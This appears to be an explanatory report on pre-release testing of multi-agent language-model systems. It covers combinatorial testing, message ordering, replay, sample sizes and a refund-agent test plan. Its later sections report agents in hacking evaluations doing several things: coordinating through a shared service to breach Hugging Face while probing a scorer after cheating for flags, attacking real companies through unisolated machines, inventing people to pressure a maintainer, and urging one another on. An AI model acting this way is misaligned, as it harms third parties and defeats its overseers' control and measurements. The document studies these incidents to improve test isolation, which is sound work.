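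In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides a question among subagents. The company's engineers reported in June 2025 that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably alter the subagents' behaviour. They observed this in practice, not in a controlled comparison, and some of the variation may have been ordinary nondeterminism. Some systems choose their own team layout and can settle on different layouts in different runs, so *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports three independent runs of each setting. Engineers can't tell how much of a change in behaviour comes from their edit unless they also run the unedited version several times.

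Both of Anthropic's accounts could still be right. The game experiment measured the finished product, while the engineers noticed what the subagents did along the way. A team can work differently without producing better or worse results on average. A lead agent also writes the other agents' instructions, so a change to its prompt can affect the whole team.

The content of the prompts probably also matters. The game prompts changed who worked with whom. In the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, the prompts changed what the agents gave weight to when pursuing profit, and average prices changed substantially.

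### Which differences to test first

Developers should first test what happens when an agent loses information, for example because a search tool fails or another agent leaves out a fact. The measured effects are large, so these tests need few runs. If removing a tool changes the failure rate as much as the search tool did in the debates, about 25 runs with the tool and 25 without it will usually reveal the difference.

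Replacing the model should come next, even if the new model scores better than the old one on its own. The developer needs to test the new model in the whole team, with the exact message formats that the other agents and programs expect. The test should also use as many agents as the finished system will have, because a model that can coordinate ten agents may be unable to coordinate eighty.

Changes to a lead agent's prompt deserve priority over most other changes of wording, as do changes to lines that set goals or tell agents when to stop. Repeated steps and failures to recognise the end of a task together make up 27 per cent of the April MAST labels. Changes to job titles and reporting lines can wait, since the evidence for their effect is weak and a small effect takes many runs to measure. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent takes nearly 400 runs of each version,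 so a developer who tries each new wording ten times will mostly measure chance.

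## Which tests find these failures before release?

A few dozen runs can show how much a team of agents depends on a search tool, but they would probably miss a fault that occurs only when two unusual settings are combined or two messages arrive in an unusual order. Engineers have to create those conditions on purpose to find such faults.

Testing each part alone can't find these failures, because the tester has to invent the part's inputs, and in a connected system those inputs depend partly on what the part itself sent earlier. Reid and colleagues point out that a language-model agent's decisions depend on its accumulated history, so it may behave completely differently after several rounds of messages. If an agent receives one of five kinds of message each round, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible histories after ten rounds.

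Running the whole system and checking only the final result can also miss failures. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a group of agents as a network whose links show which agent may use which tool and which agent may delegate to which other. It warns that success at the task is not reliable evidence that the tests used every link. For example, if an agent must consult a supervisor about refunds over $200, a hundred successful tests with smaller refunds would never use that link. Tests of single parts are still worth running first, because they need few resources and catch implementation errors that would otherwise make later results harder to interpret.

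### Combinations of settings

A team of agents with ten on/off settings has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, but six tests are enough to find any fault that depends on the values of only two settings. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how to choose the tests. One test has all ten settings off. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. This is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five.

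Any two settings are on together in at least one test, because two groups of three tests chosen from the same five must share at least one. Each setting is also on at least once while the other is off, because their patterns differ. The test with every setting off covers the last of the four combinations for each pair.

A set of tests like this is a covering array. Larger combinations need more tests, but still far fewer than 1,024:

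| Number of settings that must combine | Fewest tests that cover every such combination of ten on/off settings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | between 48 and 56 |
| 6 | between 96 and 116 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) includes an array of 13 tests that covers every triple, one more than the minimum. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers free software that generates such arrays. Adding settings requires few extra tests, but adding values or covering larger combinations requires many. For twenty settings of five values each, the software generates 444 tests to cover every triple and 3,019 to cover every group of four. Going from twenty settings to thirty raises the number of tests for groups of four only to 3,749.

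Someone also has to know the right result of each test, which may be harder than generating the tests. The easiest approach is to look only for crashes. A better one is to write rules that a program can check after every run, such as "total refunds never exceed the amount paid".

A covering array includes only the settings that somebody listed. Knight Capital's runaway orders happened only when an order with the reused flag reached a server with the old code. Testing all pairs of settings would have found this fault, but only if the tester had listed the code version as a setting.

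### How many conditions does a real fault need?

The case for covering arrays depends on how many conditions must coincide before a fault appears. A microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes has a fault that takes two conditions to trigger. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions needed to trigger each fault in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. One condition was enough to trigger 67 per cent of the faults, two or fewer triggered 93 per cent, and three or fewer triggered 98 per cent.

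Earlier studies found similar patterns. Of 109 recalled medical devices with enough information to judge, only three had a fault that needed more than two conditions to trigger it, and the most complex needed four. More than 70 per cent of reported failures in an early web browser and an early web server needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. NIST's current guidance, *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect. An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

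Pairwise testing did less well in some studies. Researchers planted faults in 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Tests covering every pair found 53 per cent of the faults, and only tests covering combinations of five found them all. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise tests found over 80 per cent of some kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults in the software's engine and interfaces.

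It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to language models. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, describes the method as based on the assumption that most failures involve few factors. The most relevant measurements are in *M³-Test* (2026), for which Wan and Wang asked four models questions about photographs and altered the photograph, the question or both. Each question had 20 versions with only the photograph changed, 20 with only the wording changed, and 400 with both changed.

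For two of Alibaba's Qwen models, between 26 and 29 per cent of the questions that passed all 40 single-change tests failed under at least one combination of changes. One model correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when digits replaced similar letters in the question, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made. Under 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed, so an affected question failed, on average, in fewer than ten of its 400 combinations. The problem would look minor from the overall failure rate alone. Wan and Wang also repeated the failed tests and got the same failure about 90 per cent of the time, so random variation explains only a little of the effect.

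With 25 tests per question, pairwise covering arrays found 53 to 57 per cent of the affected questions. Testing the 25 combinations with the strongest changes found 65 to 68 per cent, and testing in an order based on where other models had failed found about 80 per cent. In Wan and Wang's arrays, the type and strength of each change were separate factors. Many of the failures probably needed particular values of all four factors, a combination that a pairwise array isn't guaranteed to include.

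These were single models answering one question at a time. The pattern may hold less well for agents that exchange messages, since Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. A language-model agent can also pass a test and then fail the same test a minute later. For such agents, a covering array can spread a small number of tests across the settings, but a developer shouldn't assume that testing every pair will find 93 per cent of the faults.

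### Order and delay

Race conditions are hard to find by testing because events can happen in many orders. If three agents send two messages each, and each agent's messages stay in sequence, there are 90 possible orders (6! ÷ (2! × 2! × 2!)). Four agents with two messages each allow 2,520 orders, and five agents with four messages each allow about 306 billion.

Testing a few plausible orders of events may miss the fault. In the AWS outage, one Enactor checked its plan and later applied it, while another applied a newer plan and later deleted old ones. Those four steps can happen in six orders, and only one of them deletes a plan in use. Suppose an engineer tests the first Enactor finishing before the second starts, and then the reverse. Together, the two tests put every step of one Enactor both before and after every step of the other. Both tests would still pass, because the fault appears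 only when the two Enactors' steps alternate.

Waiting for a bad sequence of events to occur by chance takes many test runs. Suppose two customer-service agents each check whether a purchase has already been refunded and, if not, issue a refund five seconds later. If both receive the same customer's request at random moments within an hour, they overlap in about one run in 360, so a tester would need about 1,080 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one overlap. A tester who controls the sequence can try all six possible orderings of the checks and refunds, four of which refund the customer twice.

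Order can matter even within a single prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* used a covering array for sequences to rearrange the options in multiple-choice questions given to GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. It found many weaknesses with relatively few tests.

### Model checking

A formal model, such as the one AWS engineers built after the outage, describes a system in a form that a computer can search. A program called a model checker searches it to work out every state the system can reach, without running the possible orders of events one by one.

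Searching every state is often feasible because many message orders lead to the same state. If a state includes only how many messages each agent has sent, three agents with two messages each have only 3³, or 27, states. Five agents with four messages each have 5⁵, or 3,125, although they can send their messages in 306 billion orders. A useful description must also include information such as the contents of a shared record, and the number of states can still grow too large to search.

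If the model checker finds a state that breaks one of the engineer's rules, it lists the steps that lead there, which engineers can use to test the real program. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that the company's engineers have used model checking for difficult design problems since 2011. They write the models in TLA+, a language developed by Leslie Lamport. The talk abstract *TLA+ at AWS* reports that Amazon has made more than 100 of these models.

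The method checks a description of the system, and that description may differ from the code, as it did at AWS. The method also requires skilled people to build the description and update it when the design changes.

An engineer can't list every possible reply from a language-model agent, but can group replies by the actions they lead to, such as approving a refund, refusing it, asking a question or doing nothing. The checker can then explore sequences in which the agent takes any of these actions at any point. If one of those sequences leads to a double refund, the surrounding software fails to prevent it. Measuring how often the agent would make those choices requires running the real model.

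### Simulations that can repeat a run

Deterministic simulation tests the program itself. The simulator replaces the clock, the network and other sources of chance with versions it controls, which lets it set the order in which messages arrive and the length of each delay. It usually derives these settings from a starting number called a seed. Running the same program with the same seed repeats every event exactly.

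Amazon uses this method alongside TLA+, which Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes as central to the company's approach. According to a passage from the article that a reader quoted in an online discussion, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, developers can specify orders of events they find interesting, including ones that caused bugs in the past. The developers of FoundationDB, a database that runs across many machines, simulate a whole cluster within one process. In FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing*, they estimate that they have run the equivalent of about one trillion hours of processor time this way. This self-reported figure measures how much testing they chose to do, not how many faults remain.

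Engineers can tell much more easily whether a repair has worked if they can replay the run that failed and see whether the repaired program handles the same events correctly. If a fault appears in 1 per cent of runs, 100 new runs in a row will be clean 37 per cent of the time even without a repair.

Language models complicate testing because the same request can produce different answers. One solution is to control the environment the model runs in completely. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) ran models locally with fixed settings and reloaded them between calls. Runs repeated exactly on the same hardware and software, but some numerical differences remained between types of hardware.

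Another solution is to record the answers and replay them. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the live model does not have to be deterministic if the recording includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. The task, code and configuration must also stay fixed, and the rest of the software must respond the same way to the same inputs. The replay system returns a recorded answer only after checking that the request matches the original.

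A recording is useful only up to the point where a repair changes what an agent sends. After that, the model has to give new answers. The repaired run could then succeed by chance, so engineers should continue both the old and the repaired versions from that point many times. Exact replay also doesn't show that a system behaves well, because two agents could pay the same refund twice in a run that repeats perfectly. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) treats repeatability, insensitivity to order, obedience to the rules and progress on the task as separate properties, although its evidence comes from small spatial tasks.

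### How many runs are enough?

If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The number of runs that an engineer needs is therefore:

| Actual failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If 299 runs produce no failures, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That may still be too high for a service with 10,000 conversations a day, which could have up to about 100 failures a day. The company should therefore decide how many failures it can tolerate before it decides how many tests to run.

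The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Repeating one customer's question 299 times measures only how reliably the agents answer that question. If all the runs go to the same server, they will miss a fault on another server.

Engineers can find more failures with the same number of runs by starting with the tests most likely to fail. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a language model judged the difficulty of programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, failed 53 of the 100 tasks selected by this method, compared with an average of 27.4 in a random sample of the same size. But the failure rate on the selected tasks is misleadingly high. Across all 500 tasks in the benchmark, the agent failed 136, or 27 per cent. A developer who wants both to find faults and to estimate how common they are needs a separate sample for each purpose.

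### Comparing two configurations

To compare an old configuration with a new one, an engineer should give both the same requests. Suppose 200 requests produce these results:

| | New configuration succeeds | New configuration fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old configuration succeeds | 170 | 14 |
| Old configuration fails | 4 | 12 |

The old configuration failed on 16 of the 200 requests, or 8 per cent, and the new one on 26, or 13 per cent. Because both received the same requests, only the 18 on which their results differed help show which is better. The new configuration did worse on 14 of them. If the configurations were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to do worse on any of the 18, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3 per cent of the time. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test. If the results had come from two unrelated sets of 200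 requests, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 8 and 13 per cent about 10 per cent of the time.

Five changed results are too few to meet the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, even if they all go the same way. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), a longer limit on a model's output removed five failures and added none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 per cent. With six changes it would be about 3.1 per cent, which meets the threshold.

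Testing many settings separately also creates false alarms. If none of ten changes has any effect, there is still about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten tests gives a statistically significant result at the 5 per cent level. An engineer can use these tests to pick out suspicious settings, then retest those with new requests.

### Long runs and deliberate faults

Some failures take time to develop. If a backlog of unanswered messages grows by 1 per cent an hour, a one-hour test will hardly show it, but after a week the backlog will be more than five times its original size. A long unattended run also reveals agents that have no rule for stopping. The run should include quiet periods, because an agent may behave differently when a user returns. The failure in which Claude Code lost its reasoning occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

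A simulated clock lets a test cover a long period of operation in less time. FoundationDB's simulations typically cover about ten hours of operation in one hour, so simulating a week takes about 17 hours. With language-model agents, a simulated clock can skip idle periods but can't make the model answer faster, and every answer costs money.

Other failures occur only when something breaks. Reid and colleagues recommend causing communication and tool failures in a simulation, and adding a malfunctioning agent to see whether its errors spread. They consider this a better way to study rare failures than repeating normal runs many times.

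When a program sends a message and gets no confirmation, it normally sends the message again. If the first message arrived and only the confirmation was lost, the recipient has two copies. If the message requests a refund, an agent that treats the copies as separate requests will pay it twice. Giving each request its own number, and having the payment software refuse any number it has already paid, prevents this regardless of what the agent decides.

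An engineer can test for such faults systematically by dropping or duplicating one message at a time. An exchange of twelve messages requires 24 such tests. Testing every pair of faults on different messages requires 264.

Old versions also need deliberate tests. If two connected agents can each run old or new code, there are four possible pairings, and a test after a complete installation covers only the one where both are new. When several copies share the work, a short test may never reach the outdated one. If one copy in eight is out of date and each request goes to a random copy, there is a 26 per cent chance that ten requests will all miss it. A 95 per cent chance of reaching it takes 23 requests, but sending one request directly to each copy is certain to reach it with eight.

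Engineers can also check the tests themselves through mutation testing, in which they make small deliberate errors in a program and count how many the tests catch. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts the method to agents by altering the prompt, the tool settings, the choice of model and the amount of text the model can read. If someone deletes the refund limit from an agent's prompt and every test still passes, the tests don't check that limit. A high score is encouraging but limited evidence, because deliberate errors may be easier or harder to catch than accidental ones.

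### Simulated populations

Some failures appear only when many users or agents interact. In 2020, Facebook, now Meta, described a simulation called WW, in which bots act as the social network's users. The bots use the platform's real code, but the company keeps them apart from real accounts. Some bots might imitate scammers and others their targets, so engineers can change a platform rule and see whether the scammers find fewer victims. Facebook called this social testing because it examines how a community of users behaves, rather than how one user moves through the site.

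Simulating a whole population of bots produces enough rare meetings to study. If 1,000 bots include ten scammers and fifty easy targets, there are 500 possible pairs of a scammer and a target. Two accounts picked at random would form such a pair only about once in a thousand tries. Running the simulation on the platform's real code removes one difference between the test and the live system, but the bots still differ from real users. If real scammers adapt faster than the bots, a rule that works in the simulation may fail on the platform.

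Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before release, but recommend four stages because no simulation is a complete substitute for real use:

| Stage | What the agents face |
|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Simplified scenarios that test coordination and difficult choices |
| Sandboxed testing | Realistic constraints, but no contact with the outside world |
| Pilot | Real use on a limited scale, with extra controls and more human oversight |
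| Full deployment | Normal use, with monitoring for known and unknown failures |

Each stage tests the conclusions of the one before. If agents that cooperated in the simulation start to conflict in the sandbox, the developers should find out why before moving on. During a pilot, the additional supervision can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise the agents less closely.

Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation matches the real system poorly. With a factor of five, a simulated rate of 0.2 per cent becomes an estimate of 1 per cent. This doesn't work if the simulation produced no failures, because the estimate is then zero whatever the factor. A more cautious developer would multiply the highest rate consistent with the results. After 299 runs without a failure, that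 rate is 1 per cent, so a factor of five gives 5 per cent. The factor makes the developer's doubts about the simulation explicit, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The four stages assume that one organisation controls all the agents. A company can't put a competitor's pricing program or a customer's agent into its sandbox, so it has to test against imitations.

### Tests that EU law requires of trading firms

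Financial regulators have faced this problem for years, because a trading firm does not control the programs its own program will interact with. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms in the European Union to test trading algorithms before deploying or substantially updating them. Firms' methods must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. Firms must run these tests in an environment separate from live trading.

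A firm must also check that its system works correctly with each trading venue's system. At least once a year, it must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume they handled in the previous six months.

The requirement to test the connection with the venue is a useful model for agents that work for different companies. A company could be required to test its agent against a partner's test system before changing the agent's prompt or model. Testing at twice the highest normal volume is also easy to adopt. If two agents exchange at most 500 messages a minute in normal use, the test would use 1,000 a minute.

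But the doubled volume mostly tests capacity. It doesn't show how other traders would respond to an algorithm, and those responses were critical in the flash crash. A fixed margin also gives little protection against a feedback loop, since a signal doubles in three rounds at the loop gain of the two booksellers. The duty not to contribute to disorderly trading covers interactions, but a firm could fully test for them only in a simulated market whose participants respond to the new algorithm.

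### A test plan for two customer-service agents

Suppose a shop wants to connect two language-model agents, a front-desk agent that talks to customers and a billing agent that can issue refunds. The shop wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 has a serious failure.

It begins by listing ten settings with two values each:

| Setting | First value | Second value |
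|---|---|---|
| Front-desk prompt | old | new |
| Billing model | old | new |
| Memory of earlier conversations | off | on |
| Search of the shop's policies | off | on |
| Automatic retries | off | on |
| Refund limit | $50 | $200 |
| Refund service | fast | slow |
| Messages between agents | plain text | fixed format |
| Customer's language | English | Spanish |
| Copies of the billing agent | one | eight |

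The shop then writes four rules that no run may break. Refunds for an order never exceed what the customer paid. The payment software pays each numbered request at most once. The front-desk agent never promises a refund that the billing records don't contain. Neither agent sends the other a message after a case has closed. A program can check three of these rules from the logs, but somebody has to read the text to find promised refunds. Another language model could do this reading, but the shop should first compare its judgements with people's on a sample of conversations, and repeat the comparison whenever the agents change.

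Another language model plays the customers. *EDGE* (2026) uses this arrangement and records every reply, the agent's internal states, and each action with its details. It also repeats a request word for word, for example three times, to see whether the agent takes the same actions. If the billing agent pays twice and refuses the third time, the shop has found a request near the edge of a rule and should add similar ones to its tests.

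| Test | What varies | Runs | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 12 combinations that cover every triple, with 25 requests each, run twice | 600 | No broken rules |
| Order | The customer and both agents send two messages each, in all 90 orders, run three times | 270 | No broken rules |
| Faults | Each of 12 messages lost once and duplicated once, run five times | 120 | No broken rules, and every case ends in a decision or goes to a person |
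| Versions | Old front-desk agent with new billing agent and the reverse, with 25 requests each | 50 | No broken rules |
| Comparison | The same 400 requests to the old and new configurations | 800 | No significant fall in the share of cases resolved correctly |
| Repetition | 2,995 different requests to the configuration the shop will release | 2,995 | No broken rules |
| Duration | Three unattended runs of 72 hours, with idle periods | 3 | No broken rules, and no growing backlog |

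Before relying on a passing test result, the shop should plant about ten faults, such as a missing refund limit or a payment service that ignores request numbers, and check whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss any, the shop needs to improve the tests first.

The plan has 4,835 runs, not counting the three long ones. If we assume, for illustration, that each run uses 20,000 tokens at $10 per million, they cost about $970 in total. If each takes three minutes and the shop can run twenty at once, they finish in about twelve hours. Writing realistic requests and reading the failures will probably cost more than the computing.

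The comparison will not detect a small decline. Suppose the old and new configurations give different results on 40 of the 400 requests. The decline would be statistically significant if the new one did worse on 27 and better on 13, a net loss of 3.5 percentage points. A loss of two points could easily go undetected, so a team that cares about a loss of that size needs to test more requests.

If the system breaks a rule in any of the 2,995 runs, the shop should find and fix the cause, then start again with new requests. It must not simply repeat the test until the system passes, because a system that fails in one in 1,000 conversations on average has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, and so a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The shop could instead decide beforehand to allow one failure, but it would then need about 4,740 runs for the same confidence.

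## What if the test environment is set up wrongly?

The shop's test plan assumes that the billing agent issues refunds only in a copy of the payment system. If someone connects the test to the live system by mistake, every successful refund pays out real money. A test is itself a deployment, so its settings can also be wrong. In 2026, several organisations found that AI agents had attacked real companies or people during tests of the agents' hacking ability. In most of these tests, an agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of secret data, called the flag.

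### Agents that shared one service

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The designers assumed that agents could not reach the internet or each other. But agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared package service that was connected to the internet. The service also did not keep its users' activity separate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

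OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most the models could do. It also did not run the monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

About 1,200 agents found they could leave each other messages through the package service. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

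METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. The published description of ExploitGym includes a check on how an agent obtained its flag, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it. Many agents had already worked out their flags by cheating and spent days looking for a way to deceive this missing check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the effort did not raise their scores.

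Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the intrusion to its agents. There had been earlier signs. An agent had left a note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought down the package service. Engineers rebuilt it, unintentionally deleting the messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

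METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

### An open connection in a contractor's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a model entered a real organisation's systems. All three happened in tests built by a contractor, Irregular. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

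In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

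Anthropic found the cases a day after starting its review, although the earliest of them dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. The review missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check whether a fictional company's name belongs to a real one, but they had missed a little-known website. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the first three cases involved a different one. The open connection is therefore a more likely common cause than the company's name.

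Meta had a similar case. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta confirmed this to Fortune (2026) after The Information reported it, but gave NPR (2026) no further details. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a news report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also names OpenAI as an affected customer of Irregular. Because one contractor was behind all these cases, they should not count as independent mistakes by four developers.

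### Internet access by choice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters in a July 2026 test, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents needed internet access to download tools, and the designers assumed they would not use it against real people. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

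In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

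### Faulty environment or disposition?

These incidents have two competing explanations. Either the environment was faulty and the models roughly followed the test's instructions, or the fault exposed the models' disposition to pursue a task by harmful means. Anthropic favoured the first explanation in July but withdrew that claim in September because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

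There is good evidence that the environment mattered. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the machines had been offline. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and METR found that many agents on the message board had been given impossible tasks. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that its customers use.

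A hundredfold reduction may still leave too many failures in a large test, since a single agent was enough to start the main message board. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems under the test's settings, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to ten.

Other evidence points to the models. AISI's seven models faced the same two challenges, but the results were very different:

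| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed, so AISI does not think the prompt fully explains their behaviour.

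Anthropic tested its models more directly by restarting them partway through the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence shown to them.

| Model | What it originally did | What happened in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Kept writing that it was in a simulation | Clearer signs of the real internet made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the test | Signs that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |
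| Internal research model | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck |

The result for Opus 4.7 suggests that a clearer prompt could have prevented much of the damage. The result for Mythos 5 is harder to blame on missing information. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The environment was the same, so the difference must come from the models. But the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on a real network could differ.

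The two explanations also overlap, because a faulty environment can create a disposition during training. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files and the agent had no internet access. In other broken tasks, agents finished by unauthorised means and were rewarded, which made them more likely to do so again. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. This does not prove that broken tasks caused the attack, but it means that a wrong setting in training could affect an agent's behaviour months later in a test that is otherwise set up correctly.

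The agents also influenced each other. One agent wrote that it should not harm a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the group made the individual agents' failures worse, but cautions that the agents who found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

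The evidence best supports a combination of causes. Working isolation would have prevented the attacks in Irregular's tests with any model, but where isolation failed, the amount of harm also depended on the model. Fixing one test environment doesn't change a disposition that the model carries into its next deployment. Testers can't yet rely on finding such a disposition in advance, since Anthropic's checks before release didn't detect one this severe. But they can check the environment, and have little excuse not to. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing and containment standards.

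### Measuring isolation

Watching agents is a poor way to discover an open connection. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 simulations to be reasonably sure of seeing the problem at least once.

Testers can check directly whether the agent's machine can reach the outside world by making one connection attempt before each run. A small program on the machine tries to contact an outside computer that the tester owns, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. This would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests, where everyone relied on an unchecked setting.

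The same program would have missed the problem at OpenAI, whose sandboxes had no direct connection. The tester would have needed to list every service the agents could reach and then check what each service could reach. Even that would not have been enough, because the agents used previously unknown flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. A high-risk test therefore needs a second barrier that still works if the first fails. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for such tests.

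Engineers also need to repeat the measurements, because the surroundings change. Someone could register a website under a fictional company's name the day after the engineers check that name. Irregular now recommends checking the names again before every run.

### Testing whether agents are separate

A tester can check whether agents can affect each other by having one agent's machine use each shared service normally and leave a harmless random code there, then searching for that code from a second machine. If all the machines have the same settings, the tester needs only one such test for each shared service, even though 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs. The tester can also run the same tasks with one agent at a time and then with hundreds at once. If the agents are separate, their success rates should not depend on how many others are running.

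Clearing the sandboxes between runs is not enough if agents can write anywhere else. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

Contact between agents also makes the test's results less reliable. If 1,200 agents work independently and half succeed, the standard error of the success rate is about 1.4 percentage points. If they instead form 30 groups that each share one answer, the test has only 30 independent results, and the standard error is about 9 points.

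Customers' agents often share services on purpose. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, points out that replacing the package service with email, Slack and shared documents would give personal agents the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads itself between systems. Repeating the test with a random code would show which of these services connect agents that their owners think are separate.

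### Recording the differences from production

Some differences between a test and normal use are deliberate, so a tester can't simply remove them all. Turning off a filter may be the only way to measure what a model can do without it. But each safeguard that a tester removes leaves more depending on those that remain. A written record makes this visible. For OpenAI's test, it might have looked like this:

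| Feature | Normal use by customers | ExploitGym test in July |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous hacking requests | On | Off, on purpose |
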